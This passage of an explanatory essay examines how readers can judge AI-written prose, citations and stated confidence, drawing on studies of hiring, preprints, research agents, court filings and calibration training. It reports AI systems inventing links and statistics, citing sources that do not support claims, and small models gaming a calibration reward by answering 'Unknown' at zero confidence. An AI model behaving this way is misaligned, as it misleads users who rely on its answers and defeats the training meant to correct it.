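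By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth only about $15, and the score no longer predicted five-star work. The second finding comes from only 1,659 hires, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted success almost as well as before. But employers can't see that time, and among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the ones that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than they had before ChatGPT, but employers could no longer learn much about a worker from the differences.

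To estimate how losing the signal would affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the market before ChatGPT and then removed the proposals from the model. In this simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to need higher pay to take a job, so they are at a disadvantage when employers have little besides price to judge by. Stafford, in *When trusted signals collapse*, reports these figures as actual changes in the market, but they come from a simulation that removes the signal completely, whereas real employers still gave it some weight.

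### The turn to work histories

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site before and after 19 April 2023, when the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that drafts a cover letter for the job. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks, meaning private chats with the employer, fell by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Workers who had previously written generic letters improved the most, which moved the market towards pooling, where stronger and weaker candidates send similar letters.

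Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so they gave less weight to everyone's letters. The link with callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of the other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, but people who wrote their own probably also got less credit for them.

Employers instead gave 22% more weight to workers' reputation scores when deciding whom to contact. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages over the following months, perhaps because work histories made up for much of the lost information. Relying on past records favours people who have them, and first-time job seekers and college applicants may have none. *When Fluency Is Free*, a forum post about online writing, similarly argues that readers who can't evaluate every fluent text fall back on authors they know, so newcomers struggle to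 find an audience.

The letters may still have shown some of the effort behind them. Workers sent more than three quarters of the AI drafts within a minute of clicking the button. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer editing a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. But workers may have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best, so the editing may not have caused the offers.

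### Complex writing in science

In scientific papers, the old link between writing and quality appears to have reversed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They scored the writing's complexity by sentence and word length. They judged quality by whether a preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

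More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI assistance, but a lower chance among papers that showed signs of it. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The reviewers' scores matter as a second test because a good preprint from spring 2024 would hardly have had time to be published by June.

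Both measures of quality come from reviewers who had read the prose, so the study can't rule out an effect of reviewers' tastes. If complex writing used to impress reviewers and AI-sounding writing now irritates them, the link between complex writing and measured quality could reverse without any change in the research itself.

How the study detected AI use could also distort the result. Kusumegi and colleagues compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. This method almost certainly misses papers whose authors edited AI text heavily, and counts them as unassisted. The papers it flags come disproportionately from people who changed little, and who may also have taken less care over the research. AI-assisted abstracts also score as more complex on average, so a high score within the flagged group may partly reflect how much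 of the abstract the AI wrote. The reversal is therefore better evidence about lightly edited AI text than about AI assistance in general, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown what caused it.

### When AI help makes prose more informative

AI assistance can also make writing a better guide to its author. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model the quality of a pitch as

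s = a + e + b + noise

where a is the author's effort, e is expertise and b is the boost from AI, which differs between people. Everyone chooses the same effort in equilibrium, so effort doesn't help to tell them apart. What matters is the covariance between e and b, which is positive if AI helps experts more than non-experts and negative if it helps them less.

Suppose that expertise, the boost and the noise each have a variance of 1, and let c be the covariance between expertise and the boost. The pitch explains half of the variance in expertise without AI, and (1 + c)²/(3 + 2c) of it with AI.

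| Who gains more from AI | Covariance c | Variance in expertise explained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | – | 50% |
| Non-experts | −0.5 | 13% |
| Neither | 0 | 33% |
| Experts, somewhat | 0.37 | 50% |
| Experts, clearly | 0.5 | 56% |

Accuracy doesn't rise if AI helps experts only slightly more than others, because the boost also varies for reasons unrelated to expertise. That variation adds noise, as gaming ability does in Frankel and Kartik's model. The extra separation between experts and others outweighs the extra noise only when c is above about 0.37. In principle, accuracy could also rise if AI helped non-experts so much that the weakest pitches came from experts. In this example, the boost would need more than four times the variance of expertise for that to happen, and Cowgill and colleagues also think this case less likely.

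They then ran an experiment in 2023 in which 343 people wrote pitches for jobs or start-ups, both in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT available. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience estimated the chance that each writer was an expert, and were told when a writer had used ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, the pitches got slightly higher ratings and differed less from one another. Evaluators' errors rose by 4–9%, and they said they would pay 6–9% more for a costlier check, such as a background investigation or market research.

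The 4–9% range depends on how one measures error. Evaluators' uncertainty rose by about 4%, and the logarithm of their squared error rose by about 0.09. Their average squared error rose from 0.30 to 0.31, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Even without ChatGPT, the short pitches were a poor signal of expertise, at least for strangers, and ChatGPT weakened that signal further. Half the authors were experts, so always answering "50%" would have given a squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' error even without ChatGPT. Across both conditions, the published counts imply an AUROC of about 0.54 for the evaluators' estimates.

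The covariance was slightly negative overall (−0.012), more clearly negative for authors from English-speaking countries (−0.034), and positive for authors from other countries (+0.056). When authors in this last group had ChatGPT, evaluators' errors fell by roughly 16% on the logarithmic measure. A likely reason is that someone who has spent a career in education knows the English names of the software and methods and can use them to steer ChatGPT, while a non-expert with limited English has neither advantage. The evidence is mixed, though. The measure of uncertainty did not differ significantly between the two groups, and ChatGPT raised ratings less for authors from non-English-speaking countries, the opposite of what the model predicts.

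### Right and wrong answers from the same model

These studies examine whether prose distinguishes good authors from bad ones. The nurse with a dosing formula needs to know whether a single answer is right. The same model writes both right and wrong answers, so its prose can help only if it writes differently when it is wrong.

A work history also helps the nurse less than it helps an employer. If a model has answered 90% of similar questions correctly, the nurse can start from odds of 9 to 1 that a new answer is correct, but those odds are the same for every such answer, so they don't show which ones are wrong.

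The most direct evidence concerns length, and it is mixed. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and simple length statistics detected errors about as well as more elaborate methods. *The First Token Knows* (2026) reports the same pattern in answers to such questions. One plausible reason is that a model that can recall the answer can state it directly.

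Some findings of this kind may result from how the answers were scored. Many studies score an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, which penalises long answers even when they are right. Janiak and colleagues compared this method with human judgments on 200 answers, chosen to include many disputed cases, and found that the two barely agreed.

*HalluCXR* (2026), which tested models on chest X-rays, also found that longer descriptions were more likely to contain a made-up finding. Length alone predicted which descriptions contained one with an AUROC of 0.78. The rate was 97% in the longest fifth of descriptions and 35% in the second-shortest fifth. It was 59% in the shortest fifth, mainly because of one model. But longer descriptions also make more claims, any of which could be wrong. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being false, 23% of descriptions with five claims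 would contain an error, compared with 79% of those with thirty. Length could therefore predict errors here even if each claim were as reliable in a long description as in a short one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the opposite for questions of Colombian law, where longer answers were more often correct, with a correlation of 0.21 across 11,055 answers from 15 models. A longer legal answer probably covers more of the points that an expert would include. The correlation pools different models and types of question, so it is limited evidence of how length relates to correctness within one model. Denser prose also appeared to go with correctness, but not after the researchers accounted for length.

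So the nurse can't use length as a general test of reliability. It might work for one model on one kind of question, if somebody had measured it there. But training could make it stop working, since reward models have scored long answers higher in some generations and short ones higher in others.

There is less evidence on formatting and tone. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) measures headers, lists, bold text and vocabulary in replies on a French site where people compare chatbots, but it relates them to votes, and people can vote for a wrong answer. The "lexical" error detector that did well in Mittal and Mittal (2026), *Does the Ranking Hold?*, compares the wording of repeated answers, not their style. Hedging words are a form of stated confidence and raise separate questions about calibration.

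Experiments with readers suggest that any differences are hard to see. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people accepted about 81% of correct medium-length answers and 46% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. They accepted about 75% of the short wrong answers and 69% of the long ones. The margins of error are wide, but people did not reliably reject wrong answers at any of the three lengths.

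Readers did worse with harder questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which used questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. When the model gave no explanation or sources, readers agreed with 78% of its wrong answers and 67% of its correct ones, so a reader's agreement was slight evidence against the answer. The researchers attribute this to their choice of questions and don't expect it to hold generally. That seems right, but people are especially likely to ask a model questions they would get wrong themselves.

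### Details that a reader can check

Employers on Freelancer.com used to pay for detail about the job, and then a free tool supplied that detail to everyone. Specific detail in an AI answer is just as easy to produce. A model can write "halve the dose when kidney function falls below 30 millilitres per minute" for a drug that needs no adjustment. The detail is still useful because a nurse can quickly look up the threshold in a drug reference, whereas "Use caution in patients with reduced kidney function" gives no threshold to check.

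Suppose the threshold is right in 95% of answers with a correct formula and in 40% of those with a wrong one. If the nurse starts at even odds and the threshold turns out to be right, the probability that the formula is correct rises to about 70%. If the threshold is wrong, the probability falls to about 8%. A failed check is much more informative than a passed one here, because many answers with a wrong formula still get the threshold right.

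The nurse learns almost nothing about the formula by confirming the drug's brand name, which will probably be right whether or not the formula is. She or he learns more by checking a threshold, a unit or an exception that the dose depends on, because these are more likely to be wrong when the formula is wrong.

The nurse can also check the answer for contradictions. Training can make answers more consistent without making them more accurate, as it did for the arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so a consistent answer deserves little extra trust, but a contradiction is strong evidence of a mistake. If the formula sets the dose per kilogram of body weight and the worked example never uses the patient's weight, at least one of them is wrong, and the nurse can see that without knowing about kidneys.

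## How to check citations

A citation lets the nurse compare an AI answer with something the model didn't write. Suppose the answer is to halve the dose when kidney function falls below 30 millilitres per minute, with a link to a journal article. The nurse can check whether the article exists, whether it is about this drug in patients with weak kidneys, whether it supports halving the dose below 30, and whether the model took the advice from it. The first check takes seconds by opening the link, and the second takes a minute or two by reading the abstract. For the third, the nurse has to find the right passage and understand it. The fourth requires a record of what the model read and when, which few answers include.

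| Check | What passing rules out | How a wrong answer can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | An invented source | The model cites any real article |
| It is on the topic | A real article about something else | The model cites a well-known article about the same drug |
| It supports the claim | A claim that the article doesn't make | The article is wrong or out of date, or others contradict it |
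| The answer came from it | A source picked afterwards to fit the answer | The model accurately reports a bad article |

Suppose the article is real and reports blood levels of the drug in patients with weak kidneys, but every patient had kidney function above 40. The link works and the abstract mentions the drug and the condition, so the citation passes the first two checks. It fails the third, because the article has no evidence about patients with kidney function below 30. The advice may still be right, since the model could have learned it elsewhere, but this citation gives the nurse no extra reason to believe it.

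### Links to pages that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often web links fail the first check. They called a link non-resolving if it returned an error or failed to connect, and then looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the link as stale if the archive had a copy, because the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it didn't.

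Rao and colleagues report collecting 53,090 links from ten systems that answered research questions, and 168,021 from three models that answered questions written by experts in 32 fields. In the first set, 5–18% of links did not resolve and 3–13% were counted as hallucinated, depending on the system. The link counts listed with these rates add up to only 23,269. They call the hallucination rates conservative, but a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it would also count as hallucinated, so the rates could be somewhat too high.

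The mix of stale and hallucinated links is a clue to where a model gets its links. A model that copies them from search results will sometimes pick up a page that has since gone offline. Four OpenAI models had no stale links, which suggests that they wrote some addresses without having retrieved them. By contrast, about 65% of the dead links were stale for OpenAI's deep research agent, a system that searches many times and then writes a long report.

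Citing more sources did not make each one more reliable. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question and 8.5% of them failed, so a typical answer had four dead links. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 11, and 4.2% failed. Google's deep research agent gave 113 links per question and had the highest hallucination rate, at 13.3%. But OpenAI's agent gave 41 and hallucinated only 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems, which searched only once per question. This is good evidence that a long list isn't a sign of reliability, but with so few systems it is only weak evidence that long lists cause errors. Failure rates also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed 4.0% of the time in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

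Dead links were easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, and let three models use it to correct their answers. The share of links that didn't resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors, but in a sample of these, 89% led to pages that were live or merely blocked. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept proposing links the program had already flagged.

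These figures measure whether the final links worked, not whether the pages supported the claims. When a link fails the test, a model can drop the claim, look for a page that supports it, or attach any working page on the same topic. All three remove the dead link, but the last leaves the nurse worse off because the dead link was at least a warning.

### Invented references in scientific papers

Researchers who write with AI have introduced invented references into the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in 2025 alone. These were more common in papers whose wording suggested AI help and in papers by small or early-career teams. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

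The organisers of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejected 647 submissions without review because of fabricated references. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) tested an automatic checker on 807 fabricated references from those submissions and 150 from another conference. It caught 97.1% of them. This test couldn't measure how often the checker wrongly flags genuine references, because it included none, but the checker was also about 97% accurate on 2,450 test references that did include genuine ones.

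The checker compares each reference's title, authors, venue, year and identifiers with public records, because a reference can name a real paper and still get the authors wrong. It doesn't check whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. An author who runs such a checker before submitting can therefore remove every invented reference and still cite real papers that don't support the claims they're cited for.

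### Working links that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran the first three checks on 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*. Each model searched the web and wrote cited reports on up to 130 research questions. Software tested whether each link opened, then an AI judge read the page and decided whether it was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table below shows the results for five of the models. The last column is the support rate divided by the on-topic rate, which gives the highest possible support rate among on-topic citations.

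| Model | Link works | On the topic | Supports the claim | Support if on the topic, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 51% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 45% |

Someone checking a citation in a GPT-5.4 report has to read the relevant passage to learn much about whether it supports the claim. They learn almost nothing by checking whether the link works, because practically all of the links do. Finding that the page is on topic raises the chance that it supports the claim from 48% to 51% at most.

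Support also didn't improve steadily with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, which scored 58.8%. The leading models of December 2026 are newer and may do better, but these two comparisons give no reason to assume they do.

The support rates are probably somewhat too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have been meant for only some of them. The judge also failed claims in uncertain cases. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, as the dosing example showed. Even so, these problems can't easily explain the gap between 94–100% working links and 39–77% support across the eleven leading commercial models.

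### More searching and weaker support

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and on-topic pages stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader relying on the first two checks would not have noticed the drop in support.

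Their explanation is that models with many sources mix up which fact came from where. This is plausible, but a model that searches more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) provides some evidence for the first explanation. It varied how much of each source a small model saw, and going from 400 characters per source to 1,500 raised the share of supported claims from 45% to 58%. Giving the model the correct sources didn't raise the share further, which was 37% at 400 characters per source and 58% at 1,500. The model seems to have needed more text from each source.

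These results explain why the easy checks lose value as models pass them. Suppose the cited link works for 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, while the source supports the claim for 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.2 for a working link and 2.7 for support. If developers have the model test its links, the links might work for 99.8% of correct answers and 99.5% of wrong ones. The ratio for a working link would drop to 1.003, while the ratio for support would stay at 2.7.

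Developers could also reward support, using an AI judge like the one in this study, but this would help only if the judge can distinguish a page that supports the claim from one that merely sounds right.

### Where errors enter a research agent's work

A deep research agent usually divides the work among several models. A searcher finds and condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced unsupported sentences back through these stages in three open-source systems. Of the sentences in the final reports that needed a citation, the cited sources supported 59% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit.

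The stages that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of what they wrote. The rate was 62% when AI-Q's searcher summarised all the results of a search together, and 71% in its researcher's notes. This fits the idea that models mix up which claims came from which source.

Most errors in the final reports, including 85% of those in AI-Q's, began with the orchestrator. AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in only 31% of its sentences, a much lower rate than the researcher's, but it writes the report, and many of the researcher's faulty notes are never used.

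A citation that fails the third check is much stronger evidence against a claim from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, than against one from AI-Q. Only about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were claims that the material given to that stage didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a reference or relying on a note that had none. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims, often precise statistics that the system invented and attributed to a source that doesn't contain them. These percentages are approximate because Hirsch and colleagues sorted the errors with an AI judge, which matched people's labels exactly on 76% of 50 sentences.

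They also tried two simple fixes on AI-Q. Giving the orchestrator original excerpts instead of the researcher's notes raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of questions. Telling it not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. The standard errors are three to four points, so chance may account for some of these gains. Neither fix made the reports noticeably worse, and the excerpts also made the citations more relevant.

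### Sources found after the answer

A citation can fail the fourth check in two ways. The model may take a claim from one page and cite another, or it may make a claim that nothing it retrieved supports. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls the first misattribution and the second fabrication. It tested six agents on 100 tasks and found that they misattributed 7–21% of their claims and fabricated 10–15%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the tasks were chosen for their tendency to provoke errors. A reader who opens the cited page can detect either problem, but needs the agent's search record to tell them apart.

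In the second way, the model first produces an answer from memory or the user's suggestion, then looks for a page that supports it. This is harder to notice because the source does support the claim. Onweller and colleagues note that developers have built methods to add citations after the text is written. None of these studies measured how often the leading systems work this way.

If the source supports the claim, it often doesn't matter whether the model found it before or after writing the answer. When the source is the drug's official label, the nurse has what they need either way. The order matters when sources disagree, because a model looking for a source that agrees with its answer can find one even if the answer is wrong.

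Suppose 20 articles discuss the dose, and each independently has a 70% chance of supporting the formula if the formula is correct and a 5% chance if it is wrong. If the nurse picks one article at random and it supports the formula, the likelihood ratio is 14. If the model instead searches all 20 for one that agrees, it will almost certainly find one for a correct formula. It will also find one for a wrong formula 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), so the ratio is only 1.6. Mistakes in real articles are often copied from other articles, which would make the model less likely to find support for a wrong formula, but the ratio would still usually be well below 14.

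The nurse can recover much of this lost information by looking up the dose in a source the model didn't choose. Opening three more of the model's citations would help less, since the same search may have selected them all.

### What raters reward in a list of sources

If raters prefer answers with more citations, whether or not the citations support anything, training will tend to produce more citations. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers from two models with web search. Answers with more citations won more often. For about 800 conversations, an AI system also judged whether each cited page supported its claim. The number of irrelevant citations predicted votes almost as strongly as the number of supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. The study is correlational, and answers with many citations may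 have been better in other ways, so it doesn't prove that adding an irrelevant link wins votes. But the voters clearly weren't penalising irrelevant links much.

Researchers judging answers in their own field seem to be more careful. *SciArena* (2025), which ran similar comparisons for questions about the scientific literature, found a weaker preference for more citations and a clear preference for correctly attributed ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons, accounting for each answer's length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to. These judges could open the sources, and were probably better able than most people to tell whether a cited paper was relevant.

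*OmniScientist* (2025), which describes a platform for human and AI scientists, reports the opposite. Answers with more citations consistently scored higher, even when they barely discussed each one, and more selective answers often lost. In one literature-review case, the number of citations had an "almost decisive effect" on the vote, so people evidently don't always vote carefully even when the subject is scientific.

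Hou and colleagues also had four open models judge the same comparisons without access to the sources. Two of them, including one trained specifically as a reward model, preferred fewer citations, and the other two showed no clear preference. All four preferred varied sources, by 5 to 7.5 percentage points, a much stronger preference than people had. A model trained to score well with such a judge could do so by citing ten articles once each instead of two articles five times each, whatever the articles contain.

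### Citations in court

Court filings are a useful test because checking citations is routine there. The opposing side has good reason to look up the cases in a brief, and a judge can penalise a lawyer who gets them wrong. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions about AI-generated errors. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools.

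Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions where AI use is "established or merely alleged", though normally the court must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a British list that reached 100 cases in October 2026 and also mixes suspected and confirmed cases. Both lists leave out errors that nobody caught. Charlotin adds decisions as he finds them, so the counts for the latest quarters may still grow.

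The decline could also reflect a change in the kind of error. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a different check for each kind. A free lookup tool that covers more than 18 million citations can expose a case that doesn't exist. Finding out that a real case doesn't support the argument requires reading it carefully. Finding out that a later court has overturned a case requires a specialised service that tracks such changes. Similarly, a scientific paper may support a claim but have since been retracted. If lawyers and models now use the lookup tools, invented cases will become rarer while the other errors remain. The falling counts are consistent with that but don't prove it, because courts catch the other errors less easily.

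Some courts already require more than a check that each cited source exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools hallucinated 17–33% of the time even though they retrieve real documents.

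The Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026) shows how a citation can pass the quick checks but fail the one that takes more work. In January, lawyers filed a brief revised with an AI tool. Their opponents pointed out invented citations and quotations. The next day, the lawyers admitted that they hadn't verified the tool's output and filed a corrected version. A day later, they insisted that the cases they cited were real and supported their arguments.

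One of those cases was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, from 2002. The corrected brief cited it to show that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries, such as company directors, almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. *Perconti* exists, so the citation passes the first check. The case is about using company money for personal benefit, which is close enough to directors' financial interests to seem relevant at a glance. But the judge, Lori Will, found that the idea appears nowhere in the decision, so the citation fails the third check. The fourth check requires a record that few readers of an AI answer can demand. Will ordered the lawyer who signed the brief to provide a timeline of how he had used the AI tool, who had written the prompts and how its output got into the brief.

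Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) reports that the court later fined the lawyer that amount and did not penalise his firm. Brinsa adds in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

The correction had made the errors harder to find. It removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Anyone can expose an invented quotation by searching the decision for those words, but they have to read the decision to catch an invented paraphrase.

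## How far to trust stated confidence

A nurse can look up an article that a model cites, but can't look up the "95% sure" it puts above a formula. Finding that the formula is wrong doesn't show that the figure was wrong, because even well-calibrated answers marked 95% are wrong one time in twenty. The figure is only useful alongside a record of how often the model's other answers marked 95% were right.

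### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 80% confidence every time and gets 80 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. But it also states 80% on the 20 wrong answers, so its confidence can't be used to tell them from the right ones, and its AUROC is 0.5.

Suppose another model gets 80 answers right and 20 wrong, stating 99% confidence on each right answer and 98% on each wrong one. Its calibration is terrible, since nothing it rates at 98% is correct, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. A reader who had its record could accept the 99s and reject the 98s, but without that record the reader would do better with the constant 80%, which at least gives the right average.

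Researchers usually measure calibration error by sorting answers into bands of similar stated confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each band, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The constant 80% scores a perfect 0. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show that the same is true of any model that always states its overall accuracy. Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It reflects both calibration and ranking, and lower scores are better, but the constant 80% still does better (0.16) than the 99s and 98s (0.19).

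Calibration and ranking also vary a good deal between real models. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked several models to give a confidence figure for their answers to SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts.

| Model | Correct | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |
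| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was right most often, but its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error was about the same as its error rate, as would happen if a model stated nearly 100% confidence every time. GPT-5's confidence was much more useful, though less so on very hard maths problems, where its AUROC was 0.71. These models date from 2025 and their developers have since replaced them, so the figures are better evidence of how much models differ than of how any current model behaves.

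### Why guessing pays

Models can start out better calibrated than this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a chart of the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned internally to the options in multiple-choice questions, rather than percentages it wrote down. These probabilities matched its accuracy closely after it had learned to predict text, and less closely after reinforcement learning. Text prediction favours calibration because it penalises a model for giving a low probability to what comes next. If scaling the model's probabilities up or down would bring them closer to the real frequencies, further training will tend to do that.

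Later training and testing usually give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so even a birthday picked at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better than "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

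They also found that nine of ten popular tests of language models gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could give it less credit than an answer that looked fair but contained invented details. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know, so developers who compete on these tests have a reason to prefer the one that guesses.

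The same grading doesn't train a model to state its confidence accurately, because the reward doesn't depend on the percentage it gives. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on correctness alone, then asked it for confidence figures. It got 63% of its answers right, with a calibration error of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. An equally accurate model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores. Human ratings add to this overconfidence, because reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, as Fein and colleagues found.

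### Rewards that favour the true belief

A proper scoring rule gives the percentage consequences. Suppose a model believes that its answer has probability *p* of being right, and states *q*. Under the Brier score it expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the last term by stating a different number. The first term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the model always minimizes its expected penalty by stating the probability it believes. A model that believes 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24 if it states 60%, and 0.36 if it states 95%.

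Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, the same model's expected penalty would be 0.48 if it stated 60% and only 0.40 if it stated 100%, so its best strategy would be to exaggerate. Squaring the distance penalizes confident mistakes enough to remove that advantage.

Kalai and colleagues propose a simpler rule for tests. The instructions name a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering is worthwhile if

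p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A wrong answer should therefore cost 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper's text gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

The two rules are closely related. A stated confidence of *q* can be treated as a decision to answer whenever the threshold *t* is below *q*, so a model that states 70% would answer at any threshold below 70%. Multiplying all the points by 2(1 − *t*) doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, and it means a correct answer earns 2(1 − *t*) and a wrong one loses 2*t*. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one loses *q*². Wu and colleagues showed that this is the same as one point for correctness minus the Brier penalty.

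The reward needs a point for correctness because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can answer "Unknown", state 0% confidence and lose nothing. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that small models learned to do this. The table shows the expected reward for a model that states its true belief, and what the model would do with a question it has a 30% chance of getting right.

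| Reward | Expected reward | With a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | Answer, and state any confidence |
| Brier penalty only | −p(1 − p) | Give a wrong answer at 0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | p² | Answer at 30% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 2p² − p | Give a wrong answer at 0% |

If the penalty is doubled, a model scores higher by giving up on any question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly. When Tan and colleagues tried this on questions with some of the supporting text removed, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of maths problems but hardly changed on another. With the single penalty, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on correctness alone.

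### What happened when researchers trained on them

In Damani and colleagues' version, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the reward is correctness minus the single Brier penalty. They trained a model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of them so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

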